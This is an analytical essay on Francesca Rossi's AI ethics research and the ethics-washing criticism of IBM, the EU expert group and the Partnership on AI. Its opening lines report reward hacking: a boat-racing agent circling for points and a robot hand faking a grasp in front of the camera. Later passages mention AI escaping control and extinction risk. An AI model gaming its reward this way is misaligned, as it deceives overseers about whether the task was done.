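They were responding to cases where a program earned a high score in a way its designers did not want. In one, a program in a boat-racing game went in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. In another, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

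Avinash Balakrishnan and colleagues, including Mattei and Rossi, applied the approach to a film recommender. The program receives a viewer's profile, recommends a film and learns from the rating. Before it starts, a parent gives it examples of films that a child may and may not watch. It then learns one policy from the parent's examples and another from the ratings. The designer sets a parameter that determines how much each policy counts, and at either extreme the program follows only one of them.

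A later system applied the idea to tasks that require a sequence of actions and was tested on the game Pac-Man. One policy is designed to score points, while another imitates demonstrations of acceptable play. The demonstrations might show a player who never eats ghosts, even though the game awards points for it. At each step, a separate program chooses which policy to follow, so an observer can see which one produced each move.

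Rossi and Mattei did not report how often either system broke its limits, and the recommender's limits are weaker than the word "bounded" suggests. A film with high enough ratings may still outweigh the parent's examples unless the designer sets the parameter so that only those examples count. That may be acceptable for films, but it would be much less so in Rossi and Mattei's medical example, where a doctor wants a system not to recommend an effective drug because it would harm the patient's quality of life.

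### When people think a rule may be broken

Strict limits cause the opposite problem, because some rules have good exceptions. A ban on vehicles in a park should not keep out an ambulance. A system that learns from examples can also make mistakes when an exception is unlike anything in its training data.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied how people handle exceptions to the everyday rule against jumping the queue. Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia were among the nine authors. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read scenarios set in one place, either a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer who had dropped his spoon wanted another. In others, a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar, or a traveller's flight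 was leaving in 20 minutes.

Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half made these estimates before giving their moral judgements and half afterwards.

The share of people who approved of jumping the queue varied by degrees from case to case. If people had only applied the rule against it, they would have rejected every case. If they had made an exception only for those who did not want the main service, such as a customer who needs a spoon and is not buying food, they would have accepted some cases unanimously and rejected the rest. People's judgements were most strongly linked to the answer to "what if everyone did this?" Harm to the people waiting also mattered, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear effect.

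Awad and colleagues explained this with a theory that people have two ways of thinking. In fast thinking they apply a rule automatically, while in slow thinking they identify exceptions by weighing the consequences or asking what everyone could agree to. Judgements about the airport differed sharply from those about the other two places, which the researchers took as a sign that people sometimes judge from the setting alone. But most of the reasons for jumping the queue also differed between places, which may explain the difference.

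The order of the questions made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers suggested that people had already weighed the effects when they made their judgements. But only about 50 people answered in each order at each place, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The team then extended the CP-net to include facts about the scenario and people's estimates of the consequences, and called the result a SEP-net (scenario, evaluation, preference). A direct link from scenario to judgement represents fast thinking, and one that passes through the estimates represents slow thinking. In the journal version of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) reported that their model predicted participants' answers better than most standard machine learning methods they tried.

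This study is the group's best evidence about real moral judgements, though it covers only one low-stakes rule. The researchers stressed that they had studied what people think is right, not what is right. Much of the psychology came from outside Rossi's group. Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others had published work on "what if everyone did that?" reasoning in 2020. The CP-nets continued the work of Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia.

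### Thinking fast and slow

Rossi and her colleagues also used the two kinds of thinking as a design for AI systems in general. The two-page *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) made the connection, and *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a research programme. Seven of the second paper's eleven authors, including Rossi, were from IBM, and Mattei and Loreggia took part from their new universities.

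Booch and colleagues took the theory of fast and slow thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They loosely compared fast thinking to machine learning, and slow thinking to logic, search and planning. A system with both would need some way to decide when to switch. They suggested that it might use slow methods when the fast ones fail, when a mistake would be dangerous or when someone needs an explanation. Moral decisions might need slow thinking when two rules of thumb conflict. The paper proposed questions for other researchers and reported no experiments.

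The group later built versions of this design under the name SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". By 2025 Rossi and other IBM researchers had applied it to language models. A controller checks a fast model's answers, gives it feedback and switches to a slower reasoning model if the fast one keeps failing. They tested this version on graph colouring and code debugging, so the results provide evidence about efficient problem-solving but little about ethics.

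Booch and colleagues thought that combining machine learning with symbolic logic was the most promising way to give AI abilities such as abstraction and common sense. Most progress since then has come from larger neural networks and from training them to reason step by step. Developers have therefore achieved something like slow thinking largely without the separate logical component the group had in mind.

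### Who chooses the ethical ranking?

The main objection to ethically bounded AI is that a person must still choose the ethical ranking, the examples and the thresholds. In the driving example, raising one number from 0.3 to 0.6 changed speeding from forbidden to permitted, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either value.

Rossi and Mattei raised this problem themselves. They noted that ethical views differ between cultures and change over time, and asked whether human values suit machines, which have abilities that people lack but no guilt or empathy. They proposed a process in which researchers work with social scientists and economists, and in which consumer groups, civil society organisations, policymakers and the people affected all have a say. They wanted scientific societies such as AAAI to lead these discussions or take a very active part, and called AIES a good starting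 point.

This is a reasonable account of whom to consult, and it connects Rossi's research with her work in the societies. But it leaves out what to do if the people consulted disagree, and who sets the threshold after the consultation. Research in computational social choice, Rossi's field, has shown how much the outcome depends on the voting rule in such cases.

Other critics object to treating values as preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as the dominant approach to alignment and questions it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns against assuming that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

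Rossi's method avoids part of this criticism because it keeps the ethical ranking separate from what the person wants, but it still assumes that morality can be expressed as a ranking of options. Awad and colleagues replied that a preference model need not be utilitarian, since theirs also covers what people could agree to. Their reply works for predicting moral judgements, but for controlling a machine, a ranking is a poor way to express an absolute prohibition because it only places the forbidden option low on the list.

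### Use by other researchers

Other researchers have cited this work, but few seem to have built on it. Scopus, an index of academic publications, records 37 citations of the AIES 2018 paper. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), for example, mentions the neural network that estimates distances in one sentence. Its own method, adapted from a technique for training language models on human feedback, uses people's choices between train journeys to identify groups with different values.

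Developers align large language models mainly by training them to give the kind of answer that people, or other models, prefer when comparing answers, and by training them on written principles. Comparisons between pairs are also central to CP-nets, but someone must first list the relevant features. That is feasible for a car or a meal, but not for every answer a chatbot might give.

CP-nets are much easier to inspect than the values a language model learns from thousands of comparisons, because anyone can read the ranking and see which statement ruled out an option. The method may still suit narrow decisions with a few known features. Loreggia and colleagues gave the example of hiring, where an employer checks a committee's preferences against rules on diversity. Without Rossi and her co-authors, this use of CP-nets might well not exist, but the alignment of today's language models would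 probably look much the same.

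## The charge of ethics-washing and the replies to it

Rossi has been employed by a company that sells AI for nearly all the time she has worked on AI ethics. This exposes her to the charge of ethics-washing, which means using ethics talk, boards or principles to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz made the charge in Brussels a year later, in slides for the European Parliament where he defined ethics-washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policy and regulation (Metzinger, 2019). He also accused technology firms of funding academic research to create an illusion of action, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding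 AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

The charge contains three claims: that company ethics work displaces regulation, that it leaves products unchanged, and that company money biases research. Each could be true without the others. For example, a company might improve its products and still lobby against a law.

None of the critics discussed here names Rossi. They criticise IBM and bodies she sat on, so their evidence applies to her only as far as her role in those organisations is known.

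### The IBM ethics board

Rossi does research at IBM and also helps govern the company's use of AI. In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she said that she and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, co-chaired its internal AI Ethics Board, which makes all of IBM's decisions about AI ethics. Staff in each business unit screen projects and pass the difficult ones to the board. Rossi also said that she spends much more time talking to clients, policymakers and consumer advocates than she did as an academic.

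Unlike an outside advisory panel, a board with authority over the business units can stop a sale. But its members work for IBM, and there appears to be no public list of projects they have refused, so outsiders have to judge the board by what the company does.

### Red lines and the High-Level Expert Group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Rossi held IBM's seat. In his slides, Metzinger, another member, divides the 52 experts into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta grouped the lobbying associations with the companies and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group.

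Metzinger told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed a number of red lines, including:

- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring of citizens by the state
- automatic identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

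Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. The group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to delete any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). Metzinger said industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The non-binding guidelines of April 2019 instead list "critical concerns", along with seven requirements such as transparency and safety.

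Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use, so his account is hardly independent. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations on the group, was more independent. She too said that industry members had played down the risks of AI and that a lobbyist had worked to get the red lines removed.

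Industry was not behind every cut. The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Virginia Dignum, later a co-chair of AIES, had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Rossi had ties to both disputes, as an IBM employee and an adviser to the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with such risks. Neither account records which side she took.

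The Commission defended the group's make-up. An official told EUobserver that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics", and according to a statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring, the guidelines needed people who knew about research, business, law and data protection. That need is a fair reason to include companies, but not to give them half the seats.

The guidelines delayed the group's work on regulation at first but did not stop it. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared that the guidelines would be late. In June 2019 it published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and asked governments to refrain from mass surveillance. Pachl still thought the part on regulation "rather watered-down". When the Commission outlined its plans in early 2020, two of the group's ethicists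 called for firmer action in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* and complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and used five of the group's seven requirements in it. It left out the other two, on social and environmental well-being, as too vague for a law. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Of the four examples listed above, three reappear in some form:

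| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |
| Scoring of citizens | Prohibited |
| Identification by facial recognition | Live use by police in public places prohibited, with exceptions; other uses restricted |
| AI systems in disguise | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |

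The strong form of the first claim is therefore wrong for Europe, where voluntary guidelines came before a binding law and supplied part of its content. A weaker form is plausible, because companies kept prohibitions out of the guidelines and nearly six years passed before any took effect. Metzinger judged the outcome less harshly than his phrase "ethics-washing" suggests. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but "the best in the world on the subject". He also predicted that only the next Commission could set convincing red lines, which is roughly what happened.

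Companies have since gained influence over the technical standards that will spell out how to comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, put business interests at 55% of the 143 members of the European committee writing the standards, and civil society at 9%, in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported the 55% figure in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Standards need engineers who know the products, but a company that helps to define compliance can weaken a law without opposing it. The membership figures don't show how often that happens.

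### The Partnership on AI

The second claim, that ethics work leaves products unchanged, fits the Partnership on AI fairly well. IBM and other large technology companies founded this non-profit in 2016, and Rossi sat on its board. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its letter that civil society had an ever smaller role there, and that it had not found that membership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw that the Partnership would not support one.

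The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had joined a challenge to detect deepfakes. She declined to name the companies that had responded to the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency.

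Joining a challenge does not change a product, and unnamed examples cannot be checked. The Partnership could take a firm position when its members allowed it, as it did when it opposed using algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial. On facial recognition, its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigned for bans. An organisation that seeks consensus among such members will rarely recommend giving up a profitable product. The Partnership also seldom disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so Rossi's influence there is hard to trace.

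### IBM and facial recognition

IBM's record is more mixed. In January 2019 the company released "Diversity in Faces", a collection of nearly a million photographs annotated with details such as skin tone and facial geometry. Facial recognition made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, partly because developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. IBM offered the collection to researchers as a remedy.

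The photographs came from Flickr. Their owners had published them under licences that allow reuse, but IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019). IBM said the project was for research and not commercial use, as Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*, IBM added that only verified researchers had access and that anyone could opt out. But photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, according to Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses*, and the NBC News reporter who broke the story called removal "almost impossible". A photographer later led a class action against the company,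 as *IBM Diversity in Faces* records.

The researchers seem to have been trying to solve a real fairness problem, but in doing so they created a problem with consent. They handled the ethics carelessly, and "ethics-washing" is a poor description of that.

In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. The letter, quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), said that IBM opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Within days Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of their own systems to US police. IBM had given up a line of products, which counts against the claim that nothing changes. It is unclear how much the ethics board contributed to the decision, or how much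 business IBM lost as a result.

Three years later, on 28 June 2023, IBM signed a contract with the British government for a system to match fingerprints and faces. Home Office (2023), the official notice, sets out five stages. The third adds face-matching software for immigration, and the last is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". According to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear*, the notice gave the contract's value as £65.7 million, which was later corrected to £54.7 million. The initial term is five years, to mid-2028.

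The dispute is about the words "general purpose". Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the system compares one person's photograph with many stored images, whereas unlocking a phone means comparing a face with a single stored one. In September 2020 IBM had described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and other abuses of human rights. A company spokesman denied any conflict with the 2020 promise, saying that the system helps police and immigration officers identify suspects and cannot process video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International answered that no one-to-many use is compatible with human rights law.

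IBM's reply is right about the wording of its promise, since software built for one government department is not a general-purpose product. It is much weaker on the reasons IBM gave in 2020, because the company is now supplying the police with the kind of matching it had singled out as dangerous. TechSpot noted that Krishna's letter had by then disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022. Either the ethics board approved the contract or the company went ahead without the board's approval, and neither possibility helps the case for internal governance unless IBM publishes the reasoning.

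### Company money and research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the best-known case for the third claim. They compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for research to improve its image and to steer scientists away from studying the harm done by smoking. To see how widely technology companies funded academics, they looked up the published CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They counted 14 companies, including IBM, as "Big Tech". They classed a professor as working on ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social impact since 2015.

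| Professors | Had a grant or award from Big Tech | Had none | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories (97%) had some tie to these companies. This figure, their most striking, leaves out 16 people whose histories were incomplete. The method also pushes it upwards, because one tie was enough to count someone as connected, while counting someone as unconnected required information on every point. Across all 49 ethics researchers, the true share is between 65% and 98%.

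The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company grants than other AI researchers. Companies therefore do not seem to have singled out ethicists at these universities, although a grant may do more harm in ethics than in computer vision. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They acknowledged that they could not prove that companies intended to influence research, that four elite universities do not represent academia, and that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Their data end in April 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

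They also worried about conferences, noting that FAccT had never had a year without Big Tech sponsors. AIES, whose early sponsors included IBM, Google and Facebook, published their paper in 2021. Corporate sponsorship had evidently not stopped the conference from accepting a direct attack on corporate funding. This one case does not rule out subtler effects, such as authors choosing safer topics before they submit.

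Rossi is an IBM employee, which ties her to the company more closely than a grant would, but IBM does not seem to have redirected her research. She was already planning to write ethical principles as constraints when she was a professor at Padova, and her later work with Mattei and Loreggia continued in that direction. Mohamed Abdalla told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's view, but that there is "self-selection" because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for its money. This fits Rossi better than the idea that IBM bought her opinion. IBM hired someone who already saw ethics partly as an engineering problem, and gave her a bigger platform than an academic critic of IBM would have had.

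### Replies to the charge

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation. But she warned that some critics had made the opposite mistake of treating ethics itself as public relations, or as a rival to politics and law. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of examining questions, including whether a company should build a product at all and which policies are just. She argued that people who dismiss it lose the means to explain what is wrong with ethics-washing.

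Bietti's argument defends ethical inquiry better than it defends ethics boards. A philosopher can conclude that a product should not exist, whereas a company's ethics board works within limits set by management. Rossi's research and her work for AIES are mostly inquiry in Bietti's sense, but her work on IBM's ethics board is not.

Rossi's own defence is commercial. In *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, an October 2026 interview with the Italian magazine Formiche (Covato, 2026), she said that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces. She argued that the real advantage will go to companies that build systems people can trust rather than those with the most powerful models. If customers refuse to adopt AI they distrust, a company has a selfish reason to make it safe.

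This works best when the customer is also the person at risk. A bank that buys an unreliable system loses money and will look for a better one. Under the British contract, however, the customer is the Home Office, and the people whose faces the system searches have no say in the purchase. Job applicants also have no say in the software an employer uses to reject them. Rossi named discrimination in employment, credit and health care among the risks that people underestimate today, and said that it is often hard to detect. Buyers cannot punish a fault they do not see, so the law has to supplement market pressure in these cases.

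Metzinger objected to the idea of "trustworthy AI". He wrote that only people can be trustworthy and that reliable technology makes an unethical government or company more effective. Rossi could reply that unreliable technology in the same hands is no better, but that would not settle who should be allowed to use the technology.

IBM has a direct financial interest in Rossi's argument, because it sells software for governing AI. IBM (2025), a product sheet for watsonx.governance, promotes the software for automating compliance and producing explanations for auditors and regulators. The market for such software grows as companies take AI governance more seriously. IBM's interest is a reason to check her argument carefully, but it does not refute it. The interest is also hard to reconcile with the first claim, since a company that sells compliance tools benefits from having some rules to comply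 with.

### Slowing down AI

Rossi has opposed a general slowdown since at least 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Montgomery and Rossi (2023) disagreed in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*. They wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous ones, and to avoid broad rules for the technology itself. Her signature on the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons is consistent with this, because the signatories wanted to ban one use of AI.

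In September 2026, appeals to slow AI development met a suspicion much like the one Rossi faces. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the risk above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for slower development, and President Trump answered that this would favour China. In *Tra sicurezza e marketing, cosa c’è dietro gli appelli al rallentamento*, Galli (2026) asked whether safety or marketing lay behind the appeals.

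Rossi rejected the idea of slowing AI development at an event in Rome in November. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said, according to Pulcini's *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"* (2026). She argued that governance should be part of development. According to Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026), she added that people who propose to slow the growth of new capabilities are treating that growth as separate from the development of governance.

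A worldwide slowdown may be possible, but it would need agreement between rival states, and the failure to ban autonomous weapons since 2015 is a reason for pessimism. Still, Rossi told Formiche that the United States and China share an interest in preventing systems that escape control, and that they could converge on technical standards and testing. If they agree on tests, they might also agree not to release systems that fail them.

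The larger disagreement is about timing. Rossi's approach assumes that developers can build safeguards as fast as they build capabilities. Researchers who fear extinction doubt this, and think that a mistake with a sufficiently capable system could be irreversible. If they are right, Rossi's policy would itself require a slowdown, because a company that made governance part of development would have to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind.
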